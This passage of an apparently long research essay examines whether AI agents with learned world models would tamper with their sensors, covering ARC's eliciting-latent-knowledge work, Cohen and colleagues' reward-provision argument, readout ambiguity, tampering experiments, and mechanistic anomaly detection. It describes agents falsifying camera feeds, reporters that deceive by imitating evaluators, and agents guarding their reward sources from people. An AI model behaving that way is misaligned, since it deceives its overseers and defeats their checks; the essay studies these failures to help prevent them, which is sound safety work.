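ARC also considers looking for near misses. An agent that makes a camera show a convincing scene could have made it show an impossible one with almost the same actions. If a small change to a plan leads to obvious tampering, the original plan is suspicious. This test fails if any change to the plan stops the tampering instead of making it visible. ARC's extreme example is an agent that first installs a device that will cut the agent's power if it departs from a fixed list of actions.

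*Is ELK enough?* describes the extreme case, a plan that corrupts all sensors at once and makes them show what they would have shown if the agent had done nothing. Comparing these sensors with each other cannot reveal the plan.

ARC claims that these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. The counterexamples therefore rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that extra sensors are useless. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* makes a case for them. Owners can install many different sensors, hire people to try to defeat them, and use other AI systems to find weaknesses. They need only enough evidence to decide whether the recordings *might* be the result of tampering, and they can reject any plan that leaves doubt. Altering every record of a large event without leaving a trace would be extremely hard.

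ARC nevertheless gives two reasons not to rely on this. First, if the most capable systems would tamper whenever they could, and only physical barriers stopped them, any mistake about the barriers would leave the world vulnerable. Second, if a model has learned to predict whatever number ends up in the training data, anyone who controls the computer that stores the data can set every sensor's reading at once.

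Cryptography can protect part of this path. A tag attached to the diamond could answer unpredictable light signals with a secret code, and the camera would record the answers. Someone who controlled only the storage computer could not forge them without the secret. But a thief who moves the tag to a glass copy, or extracts its secret, can produce all the right answers without the diamond.

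## Does a reward computed from learned latents still pay for tampering?

Extra sensors and tests make tampering harder, but an agent will keep looking for ways around them if tampering pays. In an agent with a learned world model, that depends on the reward readout, the function that turns latents into reward. A short argument seems to show that tampering always pays:

1. The encoder and any memory compute the latents from observations and actions.
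2. The readout computes the reward from the latents.
3. The reward is therefore a function of observations and actions.
4. An agent whose reward is a function of its observations can raise the reward by controlling them.
5. The agent therefore has the same motive to tamper as one that gets its reward straight from a sensor.

If this *collapse argument* were right, model-based utility would collapse into observation-based utility, however good the model. (This has nothing to do with the other kind of collapse, in which an encoder maps every image to one point.)

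The first three steps are correct. Everitt and colleagues point out that a belief state cannot contain more information than the history it summarises, so a reward computed from it is also a function of the history. But the fourth step leaves out the actions in that history. Hibbard's utility is also a function of history, and in the vault it scores an agent that tampered lower than one that saw the same images through a working camera.

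Claim 7 in Everitt and colleagues' paper covers any task that some deterministic policy reliably performs. The history shows which actions the agent took, so a function of the history can reward the agent only for as long as it follows that policy. In their grid with fake diamonds, such a function rewards an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops, and it gives no reward for a detour to the tile that adds fakes. This is a valid counterexample to step 4, although nobody would use the reward in practice, because a designer who already knows the right actions can program them directly.

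So we need to ask whether the reward *rises* when the agent tampers. An agent that follows policy π expects a total reward of

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) · R(h),

where h runs over the possible histories and R(h) is the total reward that the readout gives along h. Tampering pays if some policy that tampers has a higher V than every policy that doesn't. The fact that R is a function of h doesn't settle this either way.

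### When one image is all the readout gets

The collapse argument holds for some world models. Suppose the encoder receives one frame at a time and the readout receives only the resulting latent. A true and a false image of the diamond produce the same latent and so the same reward, v. An agent that guards the diamond gets v − 0.05 per step, while an agent with a false feed gets v. Tampering therefore yields 0.05 more per step, whatever v is. Better labels can't help, because the readout's input is the same in both cases.

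LeWorldModel is close to this. Its predictor receives a short history, but it learns to predict the latent that the encoder will compute from the next frame. If taping a photograph of the goal over the lens makes that frame match the goal image, an accurate predictor outputs the goal's own latent, and the distance that the planner minimizes falls to zero. Actually doing the task will rarely bring the distance that low, since the real scene usually differs from the goal image in its lighting or in the position of the robot's arm. A more accurate predictor only predicts the photograph's effect on the distance more reliably.

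Dreamer's readout also receives the running memory h, which can carry a record of the agent's own tampering, so the reward can fall even if the images stay the same. This only helps if the history contains some sign of the tampering. If a visitor covers the lens unnoticed, the agent will keep receiving reward for a diamond that may be gone, though it did nothing to cause this.

### Ten steps in the vault

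The agent acts for ten steps in the vault with a permanent false feed. Guarding reduces the reward by 0.05 per step and keeps the diamond safe. If the agent tampers instead, it spends the first step tampering and then waits. The thief then has a 10% chance of stealing the diamond at every step, including the first. The table gives the expected total reward for three readouts.

| What the readout follows | Guard for ten steps | Tamper, then wait for nine steps |
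|---|---|---|
| The image | 9.50 | 10.00 |
| The diamond | 9.50 | 5.86 |
| A model with one state for "camera stuck", scored m | 9.50 | 10m |

The 5.86 is the sum 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰. An agent that waited ten steps without touching the camera would expect the same, so the false feed adds nothing. If the agent tampers and then guards what may be an empty vault, it expects 8.55, which is less than 9.5.

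In the third row, the model predicts every image perfectly but doesn't distinguish between the diamond being present and absent once the camera is permanently stuck. The readout must then give both states the same score, m. Tampering earns more reward than guarding if m is above 0.95. Tampering later doesn't change this threshold, because guarding for k steps and then tampering earns 0.95k + m(10 − k), which exceeds the 9.5 earned by guarding for all 10 steps only if m is above 0.95.

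The value of m depends on how the readout was trained. If the training rewards came from the image, m is 1. If the training data contain no stuck cameras, m is whatever the readout extrapolates. If someone instead looked inside the vault and labelled each step honestly, a readout trained to minimise squared error will learn the average label. When the data come from agents that tampered and then waited for the rest of a ten-step episode, that average is 0.586, so the agent doesn't gain by tampering.

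Correct labels can also give a bad answer. Suppose the camera was stuck only on maintenance days, when staff stood next to the diamond, and the diamond was there in 97 out of 100 labelled steps. Then m is 0.97 and tampering gets a reward of 9.7. The merged state doesn't record that the diamond was safe because staff were there, and they won't be there when an agent tampers and then waits. If people kept checking the vault after the agent started tampering, m would fall and the advantage would disappear, but by then some diamonds would be gone.

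*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a similar but more general failure. A world model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the true environment. The vault with m = 0.97 is an example if we count the readout as part of the model. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid a weaker form of it. A designer therefore can't expect to remove every such error by improving the model slightly. The proof doesn't show that the wrongly ranked policies involve tampering, or that a planner will find them.

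Some training objectives do even less to make a world model represent the diamond in its latents. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models that learn only what helps them plan for their task. MuZero, for example, predicts rewards, values and good actions without reconstructing its observations. The paper notes that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a fact the agent must know to act safely. If the training reward is computed from the image, such a model needs to represent the diamond only to the extent that it affects future images that bring reward.

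### What honest data leave open

Even if the model's latents contain both the fact the task is about and the condition of the sensor, the readout can go wrong, because its training data may not determine how it should use them.

Put some gold on a scale. Let w be the amount of gold, measured from its usual level, and let s be the amount by which the scale reads too high, so that the reading is w + s. Because some of the theorems guarantee recovery only up to a rotation, the latents may be

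z₁ = (w + s)/√2 and z₂ = (w − s)/√2.

The designers collect all their reward data while the scale is accurate, so s is always 0 and the reward is always w. They fit a linear readout, a·z₁ + b·z₂. Substituting the latents gives

a·z₁ + b·z₂ = w · (a + b)/√2 + s · (a − b)/√2.

When s is 0, the second term vanishes, and the readout fits perfectly as long as a + b = √2, whatever the value of a − b. If we write k for (a − b)/√2, every perfect readout has the form w + k·s. No amount of data with s = 0 can distinguish the readout that rewards gold (k = 0) from the one that rewards the reading on the scale (k = 1).

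A learner's preference for small weights can determine which fit it chooses. The squared weights sum to a² + b² = 1 + k², which is smallest at k = 0, so the fit with the smallest weights rewards gold alone. Gradient descent finds this fit if both weights start at zero. Because z₁ and z₂ are always equal in the training data, the two weights receive identical updates and stay equal.

This favorable result depends on the size of the latents. If the encoder doubles the first latent, the smallest weights that fit the data now give the readout w + 0.6s, so the agent gains 0.6 for every unit that it adds to the reading by falsifying the scale. The LeJEPA theorem rules out such changes in size because it fixes the variance of the latents, but a theorem that recovers the hidden variables only up to an arbitrary linear mixture allows them.

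A single label with s ≠ 0 would settle the matter for a linear readout. Suppose someone makes the scale read one unit too high and gives a reward for the true amount of gold. The readout w + k must then equal w, so k is 0. If the reward comes from the scale instead, the label is w + 1, and k is 1. So data about tampering can teach the readout to ignore it or to reward it, depending entirely on who or what supplies the labels. (For a neural network, one label settles one case and leaves others open.)

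Dreamer trains its reward predictor on the rewards that the agent received. If the agent stumbles on a way to falsify its reward sensor during training, each success adds a falsified reward to the predictor's training data. The predictor will then correctly predict that tampering brings reward, and the planner will act on that prediction.

### Can an agent learn that the reward isn't the goal?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the problem would remain even if the data had no gaps. They consider an idealised agent that learns its goal from its observations. When people give it a large reward to indicate that something in the world is good, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was the good thing, and "no observation can refute that".

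Their example is a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which of the two determines its reward, the agent can put paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then receives the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis that reward follows the box. Cohen and Hutter retell this example in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*.

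The opposite result is much harder to produce. Someone could overwrite the number on the wire between the camera and the agent, which would refute the hypothesis about the camera but not the hypothesis that the reward is whatever number arrives. An experimenter can always separate a distant cause of the reward from a nearer one by interfering between them, but can't separate the received reward from itself. In terms of the scale, the box is w and the paper adds s, so the agent's own experiment supplies the label that sets k to 1.

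Cohen sets out the assumptions in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview. The agent must form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. It must see the value of finding out which hypothesis is true, and be able to test them with little effort. It must also not start out strongly convinced that the box is the source of its reward. Cohen further assumes that the agent could gain enough power to protect its camera from everyone, which turns the mistake into a catastrophe.

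The condition about prior conviction is the easiest to doubt, and Cohen gives an example where it fails. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a hypothesis about planet Earth and a computer there that scores the game, so the program has no reason to use moves to test the second hypothesis. He expects the difference in simplicity to shrink for an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work, since the hypothesis about the camera then adds little complexity.

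Designers might be able to widen the gap again. One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggests covering the camera during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count, and Cohen imagines a button for marking them. The hypothesis about the box stays the same, but the one about the camera now needs an exception: reward follows what the camera sees *unless someone presses the button*. Cohen thinks that enough moves like this might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignores it, and he would like people to investigate. The agent would be ignoring it only because of its complexity, since the hypothesis with the exception still fits all the data. An agent that acted on it would have reason to tamper whenever nobody was there to press the button.

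Another objection is that trained agents may not pursue reward at all. Training may instead make an agent want whatever usually led to reward, such as gold on a scale. The agent could then confidently predict that falsifying the scale would bring more reward and still not want to do it, much as people can believe that a drug feels wonderful and never want to try it. This objection is serious for networks that map observations directly to actions, but weaker for an agent that plans with a world model, because its planner searches for actions with a high predicted reward. What such an agent pursues depends mostly on what the readout computes.

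That suggests a partial answer to Cohen and colleagues, which is to stop training the readout. Their agent keeps learning about its goal from the rewards it receives. An agent with a frozen readout gets its reward from its latents and learns nothing about its goal from the piece of paper in front of the camera. If the readout has k = 0, falsifying the scale earns no reward before or after the experiment. But freezing also preserves every mistake in the readout, so if k was 0.6 when training stopped, it will stay at 0.6.

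The agent could also keep learning but treat its rewards as evidence about a hidden goal that it can't change. Everitt and colleagues find that such an agent has a different problem, because it needs an assumption about how the evidence depends on the goal. It can't learn this assumption from data, because it never observes the goal, so the designer must specify it. Designers commonly assume that the user pursues the goal roughly rationally, but this doesn't describe evidence that the agent has tampered with. I think Cohen and colleagues are right that observations alone won't rule out the wrong goal. The designer has to rule it out in advance, through the prior, the frozen readout or the assumption about evidence, and may get any of them wrong.

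### Rewards computed from beliefs

Everitt and colleagues' version of Hibbard's proposal computes the reward from the agent's belief state, so observations matter only because they keep those beliefs accurate. It also has the advantage that a false feed would blind the agent. If the reward came from a separate camera, the agent could falsify that camera's feed and still see the world clearly.

The proposal creates a new problem when further training changes the model's encoding. Suppose a model represents 90% confidence that the diamond is in the vault as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and the readout uses the first number as the reward. After more training, the model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). The reward would then drop to 0.1 even though the diamond hasn't moved, and the agent could increase it by losing the diamond.

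How an agent responds to a change in its model depends on how it plans. An agent that foresees acting on the changed model may have a reason to prevent the change, because those later actions may be terrible by the standards of its present model (Claim 8). Hibbard saw the same danger in updating a model on which the utility depends. An agent that plans as if it will always act on its present model has no reason to influence the future model (Claim 9). Both claims assume that the readout stays fixed and that the model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

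The argument for Claim 9 uses a causal diagram. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a causal chain runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. In the diagram for the second kind of agent, no such chain passes through the future model. This method can rule out a motive but cannot prove that one exists, so Claim 8 is only that the agent *may* want to protect its model.

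Claim 9 concerns tampering with the model. For it to help with tampering with the camera, Everitt and colleagues add two conditions.

The belief state must represent whether the task is done. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent this only if some possible future observation would reveal it. Unlike the vault with a permanent feed, Everitt and colleagues' grid meets this condition, because an agent that tries to add a fifth fake loses them all and sees clearly again. They conclude that some belief-based reward encourages the real task in this grid, but they don't train an agent or give a method for finding that reward.

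Where honest observations are possible, a readout that gives reward only when the task is clearly done can push the agent to make them. Suppose the reward in the vault is 1 when the agent's probability that the diamond is there is at least 0.95, and 0 otherwise. Guarding for ten steps still earns 9.5. If the agent tampers and waits, its probability drops to 0.9 in the first step and it earns nothing from then on, whereas it earned 5.86 when the reward was the probability itself.

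The second condition is that the readout must interpret the belief state correctly. If it doesn't, the agent may get reward by entering belief states that the readout misreads. Suppose the agent correctly believes that the camera is stuck and the diamond is probably gone, but the readout has never received a belief like this in training and returns 1. The agent then tampers because the resulting belief state scores well, even though the belief is accurate.

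Everitt and colleagues point out that if the agent doesn't alter its model, the same beliefs keep the same representation, so someone can in principle learn to interpret them. But the designers' own training can also change the representation. Dreamer trains its reward predictor together with the rest of the model, so the predictor can adjust to such changes, provided that the new reward data haven't been tampered with. A later version of Dreamer avoids changes in the encoder by freezing it.

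### Distance as a reward

LeWorldModel's planner has no trained readout. Its reward is closeness to the goal image's latent, so the reward depends on everything the latents encode, including details irrelevant to the task.

Using the distance between latents as the planner's cost can go badly even if the model has recovered the world perfectly. Suppose the world consists of 100 independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, and the latents are a rotation of them. The squared distance between two latents is then the sum of the 100 squared differences in the variables. If the task concerns only one variable, such as the diamond's position, its squared difference has a correlation of only 1/√100, or 0.1, with the total. The planner's cost therefore hardly depends on the diamond's position, even though the latents fully encode it.

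Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, measured how well latent distance tracks physical distance. For pairs of images from five simulated tasks, they compared the distance between the latents with the distance between the true task states. They scored the match by rank correlation, where 1 means that both distances put the pairs in the same order. Their baseline was DINO-WM, a world model built on visual features from an earlier, separately trained network.

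| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T (push a T-shaped block) | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Yet simple regression models could recover most of the task state accurately from the latents of both. Hu and colleagues explain how both findings can be true. On average, a direction in latent space contributes twice its variance to the squared distance between two random latents, so a direction with a variance of 0.01 contributes 0.02, and one with a variance of 1 contributes 2. A trained readout can multiply the fainter signal by ten to give it the same variance as the stronger one, but a plain distance uses the latents unscaled. They prove that the correlation between the two distances can be arbitrarily close to zero even when a linear readout recovers the state exactly.

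Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, reproduce the figure of 0.13 for Push-T but dispute what it means. Moving only the block from its place in one scene to its place in another accounted for 99% of the squared distance between the two latents. The distance therefore depends heavily on the block, but it soon stops growing as the block moves farther. A move of 32 pixels already produces 88% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes, and larger moves barely increase it. The correlation is 0.41 among the closest 5% of pairs and 0.11 among the rest.

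I think Bhosikar and colleagues have the better explanation for Push-T, because they changed the block directly. But their explanation does little to reduce the concern about tampering. A planner that starts far from its goal gets little credit for moving the block part of the way, while a false image of the finished task would get full credit immediately.

Their main result is relevant to the condition that a readout must interpret latents correctly. Changes that a person would not notice in an image could make LeWorldModel's encoder place the block somewhere else. These changes reduced planning success from 87% to about a third, while random noise of twice the size had almost no effect. They were made by an outsider with access to the network, whereas an agent that acts through a robot arm has far less control over individual pixels. Still, the result shows that images very close to ordinary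 ones can have latents that describe a different scene.

Hu and colleagues improved the distance between latents by adding a training term that makes it correlate with the distance between true states. With one of their planners, success rose by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points on the five tasks. When they instead trained the latents to make the state easy to recover, the gains were less consistent. The method needs the true state during training, which is available from a simulator but not from a camera.

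*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares three ways of scoring plans with the same published latent world model. The planner succeeded in 26%, 88% or 98% of attempts, depending on the score used. A planner needs to know how many steps away something is, so the score that best predicted distance in space was not the most successful. The most successful score used no information about the true state. None of these experiments gave the agent a way to tamper, but they show that a fact can be in the latents without having much influence on what the agent does.

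### What trained agents have done

Africa and Ting note that demonstrations of tampering are still scarce. They mention a robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised agents, includes a grid with a tile that replaces all later rewards with the largest number available, about 10¹⁶. The tile is meant to show that a reward maximiser should go there. The reward did not come from learned latents in either case.

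The most careful recent experiments use PPO, a standard algorithm that learns what to do without a world model. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for a set of artificial needs that would help agents learn. An agent gets extra reward when one of four kinds of event, such as seeing a new view or picking something up, satisfies a need. The best set from one search worked well on a task with a key and a door. Metoyer then retrained agents with a free action that satisfied every need at once. Average success over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and only 4 of 20 agents solved the task, down from all 20. Agents given only the task's own reward did better, averaging 0.286, though in separate runs.

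The extra reward can reach at most about 0.64 per episode. Honest agents collected 0.592 of it on average and tampering agents 0.637, so the tampering agents failed the task for a gain of 0.045. An agent that planned well could have pressed the button once and then opened the door. Towards the end of training, the tampering agents pressed it on 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had chosen among their seven actions at random. They don't look much like Ring and Orseau's calculating reward maximiser. More likely, the button satisfied the needs that would have drawn them towards the key and the door, and they never learned the task properly.

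Metoyer's earlier study, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), found the same thing with hand-designed needs. The agents stopped solving the task even though solving it was the best policy under their reward. So a calculation like the one for the vault can miss some tampering, because an agent may learn to tamper even when tampering doesn't increase its reward.

In the same study, a modest penalty for pressing the button got the agent to do the task again. This makes sense when the gain from tampering is limited. In the vault, a single penalty of 0.6 would make guarding the better choice over ten steps, with a reward of 9.5 against 9.4 for tampering. Over 100 steps, an agent rewarded for the image would gain 5 by tampering and lose the same 0.6, so tampering would be the better choice.

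The closest case with a learned world model is in *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), where a Dreamer agent was rewarded for novelty measured in its latents. Training kept changing the world model, so a few latents kept shifting whatever the agent did. These shifts counted as novelty, and the agent explored less than agents with other motives. The agent hadn't touched a sensor, but its reward rose without any corresponding change in the world.

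*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) tested whether prediction errors in DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, can reveal interference. When the researchers abruptly changed the simulation, the errors rose clearly. In one task with a robot hand, the error in predicting observations more than doubled. An owner could use such errors to detect tampering by outsiders. They are much less useful for detecting tampering by the agent, because a planner chooses actions for the results that the model predicts. If the agent puts a photograph over the lens and the model has correctly predicted the effect, the prediction error won't rise.

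Good behaviour is easier to get when the designer supplies the state. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) defines harm by what happens to a person, not by any report of it, and blocks actions that would cause avoidable harm. Networks with this safeguard caused no avoidable harm over 486 episodes in small artificial worlds. But they were given a description of who needs help and whether the water is poisoned. Balogh leaves for later work the problem of learning that description, which is the hard part for a robot with a camera.

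No published experiment seems to test this directly by giving an agent a learned world model, a reward computed from its latents and an action that falsifies its sensors. A reasonable first experiment could use the vault to train several copies of a Dreamer agent on the same images, varying only the reward labels for steps with a false feed. For those steps, one group would get labels based on the diamond, a second would get labels based on the image, and a third would get no labels. The gold and scale examples suggest that the group labeled from the diamond would leave the camera alone and the group labeled from the image would tamper. Nobody can work out on paper what the third group would do, because that depends on how a large network extends its readout to latents for which it never had a label.

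## If a model does represent the tampering, can training make it report this?

A model that tracks the diamond even when the feed is false has information its owner needs. If the owner could ask the model whether the diamond is still there, and trust the answer, they wouldn't have to work out which latent represents the diamond. They could reject any plan for which the answer is no, or use the answers as the agent's reward. Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of getting trustworthy answers in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK).

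*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a network that predicts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. A second output, the *reporter*, receives the network's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People label situations where they can be sure of the answer, and training adjusts the reporter until it gives the same answers. The hope is that it will also answer correctly where people can't judge.

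Two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* finds the variables that represent the diamond and converts them into a yes-or-no answer. A *human simulator* infers what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the list of actions.

Suppose the camera works in all the labelled examples from the vault. Both reporters answer yes when the image shows the diamond and no when it doesn't. Later the agent tampers with the camera through a long series of motor commands that nobody can follow, and the thief gets seven chances to steal the diamond. The probability that the diamond is still there is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so the direct translator answers no, while the human simulator answers yes because a person watching the video would.

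The labels can't separate the two reporters, just as honest data could not separate a reward for gold from a reward for the reading on the scale. If the people who write the labels sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

Training may still produce the direct translator, because the network has already computed where the diamond is, and translating that result may be easier than imitating a person's reasoning. How hard the translation is depends on the network's variables. If they record what is at every point in space, the reporter only has to check whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond. If they don't correspond to anything people have words for, the translation could be long and hard to learn, while imitating a person would be no harder.

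### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues looked for labels that a human simulator would get wrong. They required each proposal to work in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample was enough to reject it.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator uses one of them, and an observer who thinks of three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer will therefore get the label wrong. A reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses, will get it right, but will still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

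AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but training a network to predict something may take much less computation than producing an explanation people can follow, so human understanding may lag behind the network's. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, even one they would never have discovered themselves. But that model might have no variable for "diamond", and then nobody would know how to use it to label anything except the images.

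Each proposal increases the number of situations that people can label correctly, and each counterexample lies among the situations that remain.

### What correct feedback rewards

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this pattern as a theorem. It uses a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. The nodes represent facts about the world, the agent's decisions, and the rewards the agent receives in training.

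In their main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather. Arrows run from the sunshine to three measurements, including temperature and rainfall, from the measurements to the system's answer, and from the answer to the reward. No arrow runs from the sunshine to the reward, because the developers have no direct record of sunshine and can't base their feedback on it. They also couldn't base feedback on the diamond behind a false feed, because they would have no direct record of it.

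Let Y be the variable that a question is about. An answer y is *truthful* if Y really has the value y. It is *honest* if the agent considers no other value more probable:

P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every value ŷ,

where P_A is the probability according to the agent's own model. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen make a mistake and he repeats it, his call is honest but untruthful.

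An honest answer is only a best guess, so it can hide a lot of doubt. After six chances of theft, the diamond is still there with probability 0.53, and the honest answer is yes, just as it would be if the diamond were certainly safe. The owner would learn more by asking whether the camera shows what is in the vault, because an agent that knows it has tampered would honestly answer no from the first step.

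Correct feedback rewards honesty in training. If the agent gets 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, its expected reward for an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer being true, so it does best by giving the answer it thinks most probable. If it assigns a probability of 0.48 to the diamond still being there, answering "no" earns 0.52 on average. Even a checker who makes mistakes may reward honesty, as long as the agent can't predict the mistakes.

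Honest answers are also true under stronger conditions, namely that the agent's observations determine the right answer and the agent is capable enough (Theorem 4.1). The proof uses an earlier result by Richens and Everitt. If an agent loses at most a small amount δ of expected reward under each of a broad class of changes to its environment, the error in its causal model is at most proportional to δ. The correct model gives the right answer probability 1, because the observations determine it. The agent's model gives it slightly less, but if δ is small enough, the probability still exceeds one half and the agent's best guess is correct.

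This result assumes that the agent's answer affects its reward only directly, not by changing something else that affects the reward. That is reasonable for a weather reporter, but it can fail when the answer is about a planned action, because the owner may respond by cancelling the action, which changes what happens to the diamond.

### The impossibility theorem

Training becomes difficult when someone has to decide which answers are true. Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator to the diagram, with its own limited view of the world. The agent is rewarded when its answer D matches the evaluator's best guess E.

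If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the agent can predict them, every agent that answers optimally is dishonest, because it gives the evaluator's answer even when it believes something else (Theorem 5.1). Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*, a broader term than "human simulator". In the vault, this happens if people label both false and true images and believe them all.

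Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training. It has two conditions:

1. In some situation outside the training data, the evaluator does make mistakes.
2. The training method is indifferent between all agents that behave optimally on the training data. As far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

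The proof compares a goal that rewards the answer that is most probably true with a goal that rewards D = E. As long as the evaluator is always right, the same answers are best for both goals. An agent that pursues D = E everywhere is therefore optimal throughout training, and by the second condition the method may produce it. When the evaluator is wrong, this agent repeats the error.

The theorem depends almost entirely on its second condition, that the developers can't exclude any agent that does well in training. Given that condition, the proof requires only one bad agent that does well, and the evaluation simulator is an easy example to find. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce an evaluation simulator. It would still hold for a method that produced honest agents 99 times out of 100, provided that the developers couldn't rule out the hundredth case.

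So the paper's title is stronger than its theorem. The abstract describes the result more narrowly, as ruling out any strategy that depends only on behaviour and produces an honest agent with certainty, but it also omits the condition of indifference. Ordinary training favours some networks over others that behave identically on the training data, for example those with smaller weights. If someone proved that this preference always selects the direct translator, the method would no longer be indifferent and the theorem wouldn't apply. Nobody has proved this, and it is less likely to be true if the translation is long.

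Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This strengthens their negative result, since honesty can fail even when no translation is needed. It also excludes the case where the best model has no variable for "diamond".

The theorem does not rule out methods that examine how a network arrives at its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, to provide feedback. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's account of a contest for solutions, describes one such idea. A human simulator has to reason as a person would, so its internal activity should be useful for predicting what people believe. Developers could train a second model to predict people's beliefs from the reporter's internal activity, and penalise the reporter when the predictions are accurate.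 However, an honest reporter's activity would also help to predict people's beliefs wherever those beliefs are correct, so the penalty would have to distinguish honest reporters from human simulators.

### Different reasons for the same image

Another way to use a model's internals is to look for the reason behind a prediction. When the camera works, a model predicts an image of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will be in front of the lens. When someone has put a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the model predicts the same image because it represents the photograph. The Alignment Research Center hopes to detect this difference inside the model, an approach it calls *mechanistic anomaly detection*. This approach looks for inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, even if they look normal, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are unusual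 in themselves.

The method starts with training cases in which the diamond appears on camera and is almost always really there. The next step is to look for an explanation, divided into separate reasons, of how the model's weights produce its predictions in these cases. The developers choose a number ε that is larger than the share of cases they think could be due to tampering. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the predictions might be the complete set of good reasons. A new prediction passes only if every such set accounts for it.

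Suppose the image shows the diamond in 95% of cases because nobody tried to steal it, in 4.9% because a guard stopped the thief, and in 0.1% because of tampering. Let ε be 0.2%. A set of reasons that accounts for 99.8% of cases has to include the first two but can leave out tampering. A new image that depends on tampering therefore fails the test, and one that depends on the guard passes, without anyone having to identify which reason is tampering.

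But if guards had stopped thieves in only 0.1% of the training cases, a qualifying set could leave out those cases too, and the method would flag a successful defence as suspicious. This is a serious limitation, because an owner uses a capable system partly to get defences that nobody has tried before.

A second sensor might help. Suppose the diamond sits on a plate that measures pressure. Whether nobody comes or a guard stops the thief, the plate and the camera agree because the diamond is safe. If a robber falsifies both, they agree for a reason unrelated to the diamond's safety. The method could accept a new kind of defence as long as it affects both sensors by keeping the diamond safe. The Center set this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

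That gap affects the whole approach. In 2022 the Center had no adequate definition of an "explanation" for a network's behaviour, and it expected explanations to be hard to find even with a good one.

### Can every fake be told apart?

Some mechanisms may also be different even though no practical procedure can tell them apart. ARC's best example comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by choosing a smaller number a and testing whether n divides aⁿ − a. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

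A system could learn the Fermat test and nothing else about primes. Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the test for different reasons, but the test contains no obvious sign of which reason applies. If someone uses the system to search for a prime with an extra property that is rare among primes and common among composites, it may well return a Carmichael number. A planner that searches for easy ways to make the camera show a diamond could likewise return a plan that tampers with the camera.

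The analogy isn't perfect, because mathematicians have found fast tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers. ARC had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms without a known efficient test to tell them apart. But people used the Fermat test for a long time before they had better ones, and there is no obvious way to derive the better tests from it automatically. ARC's post guesses that there is about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

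If it is false, the consequences extend beyond anomaly detection to training and interpretability. If no efficient procedure recognises tampering, training can't produce a direct translator, however well the labels reward one, and interpretability would face the same obstacle.

One of ARC's fallback ideas is to separate the model that predicts the results of plans from the process that proposes them. If the owner makes the sensors so robust that a plan will almost never falsify them by accident, successful tampering requires a process that aims at it. That process might contain a detectable sign of its aim even if the predictor doesn't. ARC isn't sure of this, since the process might propose plans that succeed without distinguishing tampering from other ways of succeeding.

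The worst case also may not matter much. A system that predicts cameras, burglars and glass copies in detail probably represents where the diamond is much more clearly than the Fermat test represents whether a number is prime. Experiments can test whether detectors can find this information in real networks.

### A benchmark for tampering

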